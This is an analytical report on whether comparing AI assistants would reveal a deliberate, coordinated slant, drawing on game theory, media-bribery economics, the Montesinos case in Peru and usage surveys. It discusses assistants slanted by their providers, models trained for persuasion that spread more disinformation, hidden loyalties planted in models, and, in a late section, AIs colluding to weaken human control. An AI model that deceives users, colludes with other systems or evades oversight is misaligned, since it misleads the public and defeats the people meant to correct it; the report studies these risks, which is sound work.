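# Would comparing AI assistants expose coordinated deception?

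## The claim to be tested and what comparison is meant to catch

Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini to follow the news, look up candidates and settle arguments. In this report, "assistant" means the whole product: the language model, the instructions its provider gives it, the filters on its output and the tools it uses to search the web. The provider is the company that runs the assistant.

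A few providers serve very many people, so several writers fear that an assistant could become a chokepoint, a service that carries so much information that its controller can shape what many people learn. A common reply is that users and outside observers can compare assistants, so a slanted answer from one would stand out against the others. Anyone who counts on competition between providers as a safeguard is relying on that reply.

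### The chokepoint argument

On an open platform such as a social network, a propagandist makes claims where opponents can see and answer them, and somebody usually does. An AI assistant gives its answer to one person in private, so the people with the most reason to object never find out about it.

Critics of search engines made this point before assistants were common. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, an experimental paper on biased online content, stresses that much of this content is ephemeral. It affects the user and then disappears without leaving a trail for authorities to follow. A candidate can answer a rival's poster with another poster but can't counter a ranking controlled by a large company in the same way, and the company may suppress any reply.

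A search engine returns a list that the user still has to choose from and read, whereas an assistant returns one finished answer in one authoritative voice. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that this design takes over the user's work of comparing perspectives and looking for gaps. The assistant also handles contrary evidence for the user. Someone who asks for the case against a claim receives a summary of that case, and a weak summary can leave them more confident in the claim than before.

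Users may also come to trust an assistant on matters they cannot check. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described how this happens in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), when it was still a forecast. An assistant gives correct and useful answers on everyday matters where the user knows the truth. The user comes to rate it above human friends on matters where they don't, lets it filter the news into personal summaries, and ends up locked in to the product. Search engines may already have taught people a similar habit. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is right. People therefore learn to trust top results, even on questions with no single correct answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. Ghosh and colleagues describe a worse problem, in which people who catch an assistant's errors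 in their own field may still believe it in fields they cannot check.

Barnes also noted, as a reason for doubt, that humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them, and that short encounters with untrusted parties seldom change what people do. But the chokepoint argument concerns a long relationship with a source that has honestly earned trust on other subjects. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) raises the same worry about AI advisors on phones and computers, whose closeness to the user would give a malicious or commercial actor many small opportunities to influence them.

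Few organisations control all this. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, examine how someone could misuse alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend. They find that a provider can intervene at every stage. It can filter the text from which a model learns, which is expensive but has a deep effect. It can reward the model for preferred answers in later training. Or it can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, which costs almost nothing and takes effect at once. Their main example of a provider acting alone is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently through changes to its system prompt. The case shows that a provider can slant its assistant, but it is a poor guide to whether people would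 detect a quiet slant, because Musk advertised his intentions and some of the results were grotesque enough for anyone to notice.

Providers acknowledge the danger themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI companies could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". Anthropic's document on how its assistant Claude should behave gives a milder warning that, because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Both statements describe what a provider could do. How far such nudging would move opinion is a separate question from whether anybody would catch it.

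Concentration also has defenders. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* suggests that a handful of AIs may be restoring a shared reality that social media and doctored images had broken up. That may well be right as long as the answers are accurate. But the benefit and the danger both depend on many people getting their answers from a few sources, so the optimistic view makes it more important to know whether anyone would notice if the answers changed.

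### The reply, and the terms it needs

The idea that rivals keep one another honest comes from the study of news media. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, whose work Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* summarises, argue that without competition governments can manipulate the news and news providers can manipulate their audiences. Ball and Hackemann apply this idea to AI. They want many different models to choose from, and public tests for political bias and suppressed information that outsiders can run without the provider's help. Neither proposal helps much without the other, because users need the tests to tell assistants apart and the alternatives to switch away from a slanted one.

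Two kinds of people could do the comparing. Ordinary users can if they are multi-homing, which means regularly using more than one assistant; people who use only one are single-homing. But the reply depends on cross-checking, which means putting the same question to another assistant or source and comparing the answers. Many multi-homers may not do this. For example, someone might use one assistant to write code and another to plan meals. A single-homer can cross-check by looking things up in a newspaper.

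The other candidate is a monitor, an outside party that asks several assistants a fixed set of questions and compares their answers. Repeating the questions over weeks or months and saving the answers is called longitudinal monitoring. It creates a record that private answers otherwise lack.

Both are looking for slant, a systematic tilt in answers that can take the form of a false statement, an omission, framing or a refusal to answer. False statements are easy to catch. Under Anthropic's rules for Claude, technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implication are also ways of deceiving, and an answer built from these can pass every fact-check. Users can at least see a refusal, as when DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. But a refusal is not wrong in itself, since providers use the same techniques to withhold instructions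 for making bombs.

An assistant's answers can be slanted unintentionally. An article in Lawfare uses the term "invisible source skew" for gradual changes in an assistant's sources caused by routine product decisions, such as which websites it retrieves or which datasets a company buys. Each decision may make commercial sense, and users see none of them. In coordinated deception, by contrast, many people receive the same deliberate slant, either from one provider or from several acting together or under one instruction. "Coordinated" here refers to the common design behind the answers, so a single company can do it.

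### Three cases

How much a comparison can reveal depends on who is behind the slant, and three cases need separate treatment.

In the lone-provider case, one company slants its assistant and its competitors do not. The reply is aimed at this case and is strongest here, because users can still easily get honest answers elsewhere. However, very few people may know about the slant. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the head of an AI company could have obedient AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without any employee knowing. That scenario is about seizing power, and it assumes more advanced systems than existed when the paper was published. If it happened, though, comparison would matter more, because no employee could blow the whistle.

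When providers collude, they agree on the same slant. Users who compare their assistants find the same answers and may reasonably take this as confirmation, which leaves them worse off than if they had never checked. The slant then has to be exposed by a provider outside the agreement, a source that is not an assistant, or a participant who breaks the agreement. Providers are not necessarily independent just because there are several of them. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but it also warns that a serious risk remains where several companies have similar capabilities.

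A shared slant is one that several assistants have in common, for whatever reason. It can come from outside the providers, without any contact between the companies. One possible cause is a government order. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require AI-generated content to agree with "socialist core values", and they bind every provider in that market. Another is the training data. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models also leave things out when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state censorship has shaped the text available for training in that language. In this case the censor acted deliberately but the Western developers did not. Feedback between people and AI systems can produce a similar result without a censor, and Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, see it already making ideas more uniform.

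### Alarm and protection

People who say that comparing AI assistants "works" may mean that it raises an alarm about a slant or that it protects the people exposed to one. Raising an alarm requires one credible person to notice the slant, whereas protection requires most of those exposed to notice it or hear about it.

Someone can be almost certain to detect a lie even when it deceives nearly everyone who reads it. In an invented example, Dana Holt is running for governor and, as a county councillor, voted against closing the local hospital. One provider wants Holt to lose and has instructed its assistant (Assistant A) to tell people who ask about the candidate that Holt voted for the closure. Suppose that 100,000 voters read this and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of checking it and realising that it is false. The chance that at least one voter does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000,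 or more than 99.99 percent, and the expected number is ten. An alarm is almost certain, provided that one of the ten is somebody whom others will believe, but about 99,990 voters still think that Holt voted for the closure.

The calculation assumes that each voter's chance of catching the deception is independent of the others', which can be wrong. If the other assistants repeat the claim, everyone who cross-checks between assistants will miss the deception, and having 100,000 voters instead of 100 no longer helps much.

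### From a slanted answer to its exposure

Exposing the false answer about Holt takes five steps, and an attempt must succeed at all of them. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the attempt would succeed about a third of the time.

1. Someone sees a second answer. A voter who has read that Holt voted for the closure asks Assistant B the same question, or looks up the council's minutes. Most questions do not seem to call for this, least of all when the first answer is fluent and fits what the voter already suspected. A monitor can do the asking instead, but only if somebody put Holt's voting record on its list of questions. Rival AIs might conceivably expose one another unprompted, though nothing in the example depends on it.

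2. The answers differ. With a lone provider they do: Assistant B reports that Holt voted against. Under collusion Assistant B repeats the lie. It also repeats the lie if the falsehood comes from an outside cause, say a fake local news site that both assistants retrieve when someone asks about Holt. Only the minutes would then give the voter a different answer.

3. Someone recognises the difference as a slant. Two assistants can disagree because one of them made an ordinary mistake, and the voter has no immediate way of telling which. Some will side with the assistant they have used for longer. The minutes settle the matter here because the claim is plainly false. Had the provider been subtler, Assistant A might have stated only that Holt sat on the council that closed the hospital, which is true, and left out the vote. To call that a slant, an observer would need to show that the omission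 recurs, and that answers about Holt's opponent do not suffer from anything like it.

4. Someone establishes the cause. The provider's instruction, the fake news site and a plain error in the model could all produce the same sentence about Holt. They call for different remedies, and only the instruction convicts the provider of deception. Meanwhile the provider can delete the instruction in a moment, describe the episode as a glitch and invite everyone to test the corrected product. Without saved answers from before the change, there may be little left to examine.

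5. The news reaches those deceived. A newspaper reports that Assistant A misled voters about Holt. The voters who most need the report are those who rely on Assistant A for their news, and they may meet it as a two-line summary written by Assistant A, or not at all. It also has to arrive in time. A correction published the week after the election completes the alarm and protects nobody who has already voted.

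## What must hold for competition to bring out the truth

In the Holt example, the voter could learn the truth from Assistant B because its provider had no stake in the election. A real market might have no disinterested provider. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when competition between biased sources still gives people good information, and when one powerful party can afford to silence every source. Both results rest on assumptions that AI assistants only partly meet.

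### A market where every assistant is biased

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who must act without knowing some important fact, but who can ask several AIs that know more than she does. In its example, the user is a doctor choosing a treatment, and each AI is made or sponsored by a drug company. Each AI's objective gives weight both to the patient's recovery and to the doctor prescribing that company's drug.

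Each provider first fixes how its assistant will reply at every point in any conversation. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the assistants. Then a case comes up, she talks to them, and she acts. The analysis covers Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

A utility function assigns a value to each combination of an action a and a state of the world y. Let u be the user's utility function and U₁ to Uₖ those of the k providers. The model's main condition is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

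|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes within ε of the user's own. The set of all possible weighted mixes is called the convex hull of the providers' utility functions, so the user's aims must lie in or near that hull. No single provider's aims have to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof. In the medical example, a simple average works as long as all the relevant drug companies take part, because a prescription one company wins is one another loses.

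A user with only one biased AI has much weaker protection. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a user who guesses the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI that knows all the answers and wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. When the AI pursues that aim as well as it can, her score is at most 1.5 times what she would have scored alone. If the questions are unrelated to one another, she gains nothing from the AI's advice.

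### Opposite biases cancel and shared ones remain

Suppose the provider of Assistant A wants Holt to lose and the provider of Assistant B wants Holt to win. Let u measure how well the voter's ballot serves her, from 0 to 1, and let b be a bonus that applies when she votes for Holt. The providers' utilities are then u − b and u + b. Their average is u, so ε is zero no matter how large b is.

To see why this protects her, suppose both assistants mislead her, and consider what would change if she got honest answers instead. She would vote better, and each provider would gain as much from that as she would. She might also become more or less likely to vote for Holt, but whatever one provider lost from that, the other would gain. The providers' combined gain would therefore be twice hers, so at least one of them would do better by offering an honest assistant. This means that a market in which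 both mislead her is not in equilibrium. The general proof uses the same argument with weights.

This argument works only if the providers' utilities include the user's utility, u. If two providers are pure propagandists with utilities −b and +b, their utilities average to zero, and no mix of them gives u. Providers must therefore care at least a little whether the user is well served, perhaps because they want to keep her as a customer.

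Now add a second item to the ballot, a tax on data centres that both providers oppose. Let s be a bonus that counts whenever the voter rejects the tax. The utilities become u − b + s and u + b + s, and with weight w on the first provider their mix is

w(u − b + s) + (1 − w)(u + b + s) = u + (1 − 2w)b + s.

Setting w to one half removes b, but no value of w removes s unless s is a multiple of b. A thousand more providers with the same s would not help. Here s is a slant that all the providers share, and competition gives none of them a reason to correct it.

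The damage grows with the size of the shared bias. Under the theorems, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned assistant would have given her, minus 2ε. If rejecting the tax is worth 0.1 to each provider, the constant c can absorb half of that, which leaves ε at 0.05, so she loses at most 0.1. If rejecting it is worth 1, the limit on her loss rises to 1, which is everything she has at stake, and the theorems no longer guarantee her anything.

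A provider that tries to serve its users can also fall short by accident. Collina and colleagues show that if such errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of providers will meet the condition. With equal weights and a 5% risk of failure, it is enough for the number of providers, k, to exceed [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln 0.05] / 2ε². For a choice between two actions in two possible states, with ε at 0.1, that means 254 providers. Fewer may be enough, since the formula gives an upper bound on the number needed and unequal weights can fit better. But with only a handful of leading assistants, we cannot count on errors averaging out, even if they are independent, which is doubtful.

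### Choosing one assistant after testing them all

The paper's three main results differ in what they ask of the user.

In the first, she consults every assistant before each decision and draws the correct conclusions from what she hears. If a single perfectly aligned assistant could have taught her the best action, then in every equilibrium she does as well as she would have with that assistant, less 2ε.

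The second result allows for a less calculating user. She truthfully tells the assistants what she currently believes, and she picks better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best. This reduces her payoff by at most a further ln(m)/λ, plus an error term that shrinks as conversations get longer. Here m is the number of options and λ measures how reliably she chooses the better one. The result requires her knowledge and the assistants' knowledge to overlap, so that each is of some use without the other.

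The third matters most for the question of comparison. The user evaluates all the assistants once, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one. She gets the same guarantee, again minus 2ε, with no extra assumption about who knows what. So someone who uses only one assistant can benefit from competition as much as someone who consults five before every decision. Few people could carry out the evaluation themselves, but they could rely on good published evaluations instead. The reply to the chokepoint argument would then depend far less on how many people use several assistants.

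However, the theorem concerns the user's average benefit over all her questions, and an average can hide a rare lie. Suppose that Assistant A gets 95% of ordinary questions right but always lies on one political topic, which makes up one question in 1,000. It scores 94.9% overall. An honest rival that gets 94% right scores lower, so a sensible user chooses Assistant A. A published ranking would protect her from this only if it reported slant on sensitive topics separately from general quality.

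In the basic model, a rival could match Assistant A's quality without the lie, because all the providers have the same information. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption. The user is then guaranteed only to do as well as she could with a perfectly aligned assistant that used just the information every provider has. A provider well ahead of its competitors can therefore slant its answers somewhat and keep its users, because its answers are still better than the alternatives.

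The evidence for the central condition comes from small experiments. In one, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its ratings as the user's. They reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 imperfect AIs. The best weighted mix of these AIs had about 52% less error than the best single one. But the same model generated the ratings for both the user and the AIs, so the experiment could not detect any slant built into that model.

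A test with film ratings was harder, because the target was the average rating real people had given. The best mix cut the error by more than 70%. A plain average of the 100 AIs did worse than the best single AI, as one would expect if many of them erred in the same direction. On American opinion surveys, mixes of up to nine language models matched individual respondents better than any one model did. These tests concern tastes and opinions, so they don't show whether the commercial and political aims of real providers surround those of their users.

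The researchers also computed equilibria for invented markets of up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem guaranteed and often did better. In most cases, adding just a second provider helped her significantly. These results are encouraging for small markets, although the simulated providers always followed the game's rules.

### Where real assistants depart from the model

The model requires commitment, meaning that a provider fixes its assistant's behaviour before the user chooses and keeps to it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training an AI model is slow and expensive. But a provider can rewrite a system prompt at any time, as the Grok case showed. An assistant could do very well in an evaluation in September and start lying about Holt in the last week of October. An evaluation is good evidence only about the version tested, so the assumption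 holds only as far as monitors keep repeating their tests.

The user must also know how each assistant behaves, which is a larger departure from reality. In the model, she knows that Assistant A tells everyone Holt voted for the hospital closure, whatever Holt did, so she ignores the claim. Providers can withhold or blur information, but they can't make her believe something false on average. The same is true in Yachbes and Tardos's model, where even the worst adviser never leaves the user worse off than she was without one. Ordinary deception works on people who don't know the policy behind an answer. The theorems therefore describe a market in which somebody has already exposed each assistant's habits. They show how valuable that would be, but they give no reason to think competition alone will do it.

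Providers also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to hers, so the condition holds exactly. But if each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half the guilty ones, which is the largest share that still leaves the judge willing to acquit. After combining the two accounts, she scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 if she had perfect information. She would have scored the same 5/3 by convicting everybody without listening to either lawyer, so hearing from two sources with opposite biases did not help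 her.

Assistants might be in much the same position today. If hardly anyone compares assistants' political answers, a provider has little reason to consider its rivals when deciding how to slant its own. Even providers that tried to respond to their rivals could find it hard. Yachbes and Tardos report that finding an equilibrium among several such senders is computationally intractable in general.

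The original model has one user, or many with identical aims. The follow-up on personalisation allows users to differ, and finds that competition still protects each of them if providers can tailor their assistants to individuals. If every provider must offer the same assistant to everybody, there are equilibria in which all users learn almost nothing. A provider may withhold information from everybody because of what some users would do with it. However, an assistant that answers each person differently is much harder for monitors to check from outside.

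Finally, the user must reward what is good for her. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both increases occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. These results are compatible with Collina and colleagues' paper, because their user rewards what helps her, while El and Zou's audiences rewarded whatever appealed to them. Competition pushes assistants towards whatever people choose by, so if people choose by charm or by agreement with their own views, more competing assistants could make the answers worse.

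### The price of silencing everyone

A Nash equilibrium also assumes that providers act separately. The theorems don't cover providers that sign an agreement, or a government that pays or pressures all of them. The best model for that case comes from the study of news media.

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) ask when a government can buy the silence of the press. In their model, a politician has done something bad, and *n* news outlets have proof. The outlets that publish it share equally an audience worth *a* in total. The politician can pay each outlet to keep quiet. Delivering one unit of benefit to an outlet costs the politician *τ*, which is high if the law or the outlet's ownership makes secret favours difficult. Staying in office is worth *r* to the politician.

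The politician must pay each outlet as if it were the only one with the news. If all the others have agreed to keep quiet, the last outlet would have the story to itself and could earn the full a, and every outlet is in that position. The total cost of silence is therefore nτa. If a bribe only had to replace an outlet's normal share of the audience, a/n, the whole press would cost τa, however many outlets there were. Silence is worth buying only if r is greater than nτa.

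For example, let r be 100, a be 10 and τ be 2. Silencing each outlet then costs 20. The politician pays 80 to silence four outlets, but doesn't try to silence six because that would cost 120, which is more than r.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. In those where the top five newspapers held more than 75% of the market, leaders had been in office for 10.8 years on average, versus 5.3 elsewhere, and corruption was higher. Besley and Prat rightly warn against reading this as causal, since a long-serving leader may be the reason that few newspapers are left.

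Under this model, each additional independent provider of AI assistants raises the price of a coordinated deception. The providers must be independent because two assistants under one owner require only one bribe. Three of the model's terms also look worse for AI than for newspapers.

The first is a, the reward for telling the truth when the others lie. A newspaper with a scoop sells more copies because people can see the headline. If only one assistant tells the truth about Holt, it gains few users unless people notice that the others are lying. When users do not compare assistants, a is close to zero and an assistant loses little by staying silent, so cross-checking would deter collusion as well as detect it.

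Besley and Prat expect τ to be lower, and influence therefore easier, for companies with many other business interests, because a government can reward them through regulation or contracts without handing over any money. Several AI providers are companies of that kind. A government that can order every provider to comply, as China's can, doesn't have to win over each one separately, because one rule covers ten providers about as easily as two.

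The third condition is wide reach. In the basic model, one outlet that publishes informs every voter, but an honest assistant informs only the people who ask it.

### Peru under Montesinos

Peru in the 1990s offers an unusually direct test. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori by bribing politicians, judges and the media. He demanded receipts and filmed the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid to each of these checks on his power.

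Montesinos spent more than $3 million a month on television, compared with less than $300,000 on the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress and roughly $250,000 on judges. McMillan and Zoido explain the gap partly by the reasoning in Besley and Prat's model. Montesinos needed only some of the politicians, and paid 17 of the 69 opposition members of Congress, so if one asked too much, he could turn to another. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could have exposed him, so each could hold out for a high price. He bought all five private broadcasters and a cable news service. The largest, Channel 4, received $1.5 million a month.

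Montesinos left one cable station, Channel N, alone. It had only tens of thousands of subscribers, since most Peruvians could not afford it, and it belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper whose owners may have valued its reputation too highly to sell. Montesinos seems to have thought such outlets were too small to matter. On one tape he dismisses *El Comercio*'s print run and says, "What worries me is Channel 4."

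In September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides, and played it at a press conference. Channel N showed it over and over. The bribed channels then began to broadcast it too, despite threats from Montesinos, and the government collapsed. Perhaps so many people had already seen or heard of the tape that the bribed channels could no longer ignore it.

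The case supports the idea that a single independent source can bring down an expensive system of silence, but the source was not enough by itself. Channel N had been broadcasting independent journalism for some time without endangering the government. When the main channels ignored an opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos boasted that it "never existed", although McMillan and Zoido note that Channel N had shown it. They also list *El Comercio*, another newspaper and a magazine among the media he never captured. Peruvians who wanted a second account could find one, and for years this changed little. Matters changed when proof that nobody could explain away emerged and then spread to the channels that most people watched. Fujimori had won his third term three and a half months earlier, in an election widely thought to be rigged.

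In the terms used here, Channel N raised the alarm and the large channels provided the protection. A small independent assistant might also raise the alarm, but it would need evidence like the tape, perhaps a leaked system prompt or a long record of saved answers. It would also lack one of television's strengths, because someone who learns the truth in a private chat doesn't know who else has heard it. McMillan and Zoido argue that a broadcast lets viewers know that everyone else has seen it too, which makes them readier to act together.

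### Whether AIs would collude or expose one another

So far the colluding parties have been companies, but as AI systems become more capable, they might also collude on their own, against the wishes of the companies that made them. Collina and colleagues point out that the players in their game could be AIs that learned the wrong aims in training, in which case the assumption that the players act separately applies to the AIs themselves.

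People who expect collusion argue that it needs very little agreement. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another while conquering the Americas, and AIs with different goals could likewise share an interest in weakening human control. They might also be able to build trust in ways humans can't, such as by inspecting another AI's code or running a copy of it to see whether it keeps its promises. Two AIs built from the same model might not even need to communicate. Each could reason that the other thinks as it does and will make the same choice, so cooperating is better for both.

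Sceptics reply that these tools hardly exist. Current AI systems have no written list of goals that another system could read and verify. If two AIs inspected the billions of numbers that make up each other's models, they would be more like two people trying to negotiate by studying each other's brain scans. Running a copy of another system helps only if the copy can't tell it is being tested, and AIs would find such a test as hard to build as humans do. Similarity doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since humans are very similar to one another and regularly betray each other.

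Even if AIs did not collude, they might not expose each other's deception. Assistant B normally never sees what Assistant A told the voter, so it can't contradict A's answer unless she shares it. If she does, she may still trust A, treat B's objection as one argument among many, or stop trusting both. Democracies have survived politicians' long reliance on expert advisers with their own agendas, but those politicians could usually follow the argument themselves and could also ask people who were not the same kind of expert. Both safeguards weaken as the subject gets harder and more of the available advice comes from AI.

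The sceptics seem right about the near term, at least for questions on which the parties' interests conflict. A provider that wants Holt to win and one that wants Holt to lose would each have a reason to break an agreement to lie about Holt. But both providers gain from the same lie about the tax on data centres, and each can tell it without an agreement that anyone could betray or discover. Questions about how to regulate AI, who pays when it causes harm and how far people should trust it also involve a shared interest, whether it belongs to the companies or to the AIs. Agreement between assistants on these questions is weak evidence that they are right, so a useful comparison has to include a source with nothing to gain from the answer.

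## Find out how many people compare answers

Cross-checking can catch or deter a slant, but both effects depend on how many people do it. Most figures instead measure how many people use more than one assistant, which is easier to count. Those figures range from 14% to 93%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

### Regular use and any use

In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of Americans who used AI chatbot apps used only one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. These figures come from *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief by the mobile app tracking firm Apptopia, which counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. The February edition, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), counted anyone who had opened an app even once, and reported that about 20% used at least two.

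Surveys find more overlap. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults say they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*, based on the same survey of 5,119 people, that only about half of adults use any chatbot. The average user therefore named about 2.3 assistants.

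For that average to hold, at least about 18% of adults, or more than a third of users, must use two or more assistants. A few enthusiasts who use everything can't account for all of the overlap, because so few people use Claude or Character.ai.

The highest figures come from surveys of frequent users. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. Its respondents came mainly from Reddit forums on AI and productivity, and about 80% used an assistant daily, compared with roughly half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey. A survey in *LLMartini* (2025), a paper on a tool for combining several models, puts the share of respondents using multiple assistants at 93%, but 72% of them used a language model more than five times a day.

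| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Using two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia, second quarter of 2026 | US app users | Opening an app five times in a month | 14% |
| Apptopia, February 2026 | App users | Opening an app once | About 20% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults who use chatbots | Saying they ever use it | At least a third (implied) |
| Awan and colleagues | Members of technology forums and networks | Any active use in six months | 82% |
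| *LLMartini* | Mostly heavy users | Reported use | 93% |

App data record what people did, so they don't depend on memory as surveys do. But they leave out browser use, so someone who has ChatGPT on a phone and uses Claude in a browser at work appears to use one assistant. App data also leave out the AI summaries at the top of search results, which six in ten US adults say they read, according to Gottfried and colleagues. That is more than use chatbots, and many of these readers may not think of the summary as an assistant's answer.

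Surveys that count any use have the opposite fault, because they include people who tried Gemini once or found it already installed on their phones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of AI users with Android phones use Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, and attributes the gap mostly to default placement.

Apptopia's 14% is the best estimate of how many people regularly use more than one assistant, but the number who could compare answers may be higher. Someone who relies on ChatGPT and opens Gemini twice a month, only when an answer looks wrong, is an ideal cross-checker, yet the five-times rule would count them as using only one assistant.

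People who add a second assistant don't necessarily use the first one less, either. Apptopia looked at four groups of people who already used one app and downloaded another, and compared the 30 days before the download with the 30 days after. In three groups, people kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

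EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that the two services' users overlap by 95%, so almost everyone who uses ChatGPT has a second source within reach. But the figure includes people who never use Google to check an AI's answers, such as those who use it only to find a plumber. And a voter who does search for Holt's record may read only the AI summary at the top of the page, in which case she has compared two AI answers.

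### News use and the misread 4%

Assistants are still a minor source of news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that in the institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of adults in the United States use chatbots to get news, though they did not ask about a particular week.

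About nine in ten of the people who get news from assistants depend mainly on something else, so they can compare without trying to. If Assistant A misreports a story that is also on the evening news, its users may come across the truth there. The most intensive news consumers are also more likely to use chatbots for news (18%) than people who look at news once a day (7%). But this protection covers only what other outlets are reporting. A voter would turn to an assistant for details such as a council vote from several years ago, which may not appear in any of those outlets.

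Thirty-three percent of people who get news from chatbots say they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This apparent check relies on the assistant to judge the sources that could contradict it. If Assistant A persuades the voter that the newspaper reporting Holt's record accurately is unreliable, she may dismiss its correction. According to the Reuters Institute, asking chatbots to assess sources ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there have good reason to doubt their newspapers, and they would have few other ways to discover that an assistant was slanted too.

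Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all survey respondents said that they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the underlying news source. Those respondents include the great majority who never use chatbots for news. Amy Ross Arguedas, who worked on the survey, explains in Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that the figure is low largely because so few people do. Some coverage, such as PPC Land's *News sites are dying*, attributes the figure to "chatbot users across 27 markets", which wrongly suggests that 96% of users seldom look at a source.

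In those 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through, which is about 44% of chatbot news users. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. In South Korea, where the figures are 14% and 8%, it is more than half. The corresponding figures for search engines (19%) and social media (17%) are also shares of all respondents, so they don't show that chatbot users are less likely to click through than people who search.

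Users of all three services most often click for more detail. But chatbot users were more likely than the others to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source, so some of them do click to check the news.

Still, 44% is probably too high as a measure of behaviour. Ross Arguedas warns that people forget what they did and tend to give answers that make them look good, and most people would like to be seen checking their sources. Traffic logs held by providers and publishers would be more reliable. Clicking is also a limited check because the assistant chose the link. It can expose an invented quotation, but not a source that the assistant left out. If Assistant A leaves out Holt's vote and links to a news story that also omits it, a voter who clicks will find nothing wrong.

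### Two assistants, one question

People often use two assistants for the same kind of task. In the PYMNTS data, 70% of respondents used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini. If the two figures describe the same people, at least 30% must have used both, because the figures add up to 130%. For shopping, the figures are 60% and 57%, so the minimum is 17%. But people who use both for shopping may not be comparing answers, since they could ask one about shoes and the other about televisions.

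For the diary study *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people in their twenties to record each use of an assistant over four days, and then interviewed them. All ten had a main assistant and at least one secondary one, and most divided work between their assistants. For instance, one participant collected ideas for an essay in ChatGPT and had Claude polish the prose.

Four of the ten cross-checked answers when they needed reliable information, usually by pasting one assistant's answer into another. One gave ChatGPT Claude's answer and asked for its opinion, hoping to start a debate. Another asked Gemini for evidence for something ChatGPT had said, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. That procedure would catch many honest mistakes, but it relies on the suspected assistant for the final judgment.

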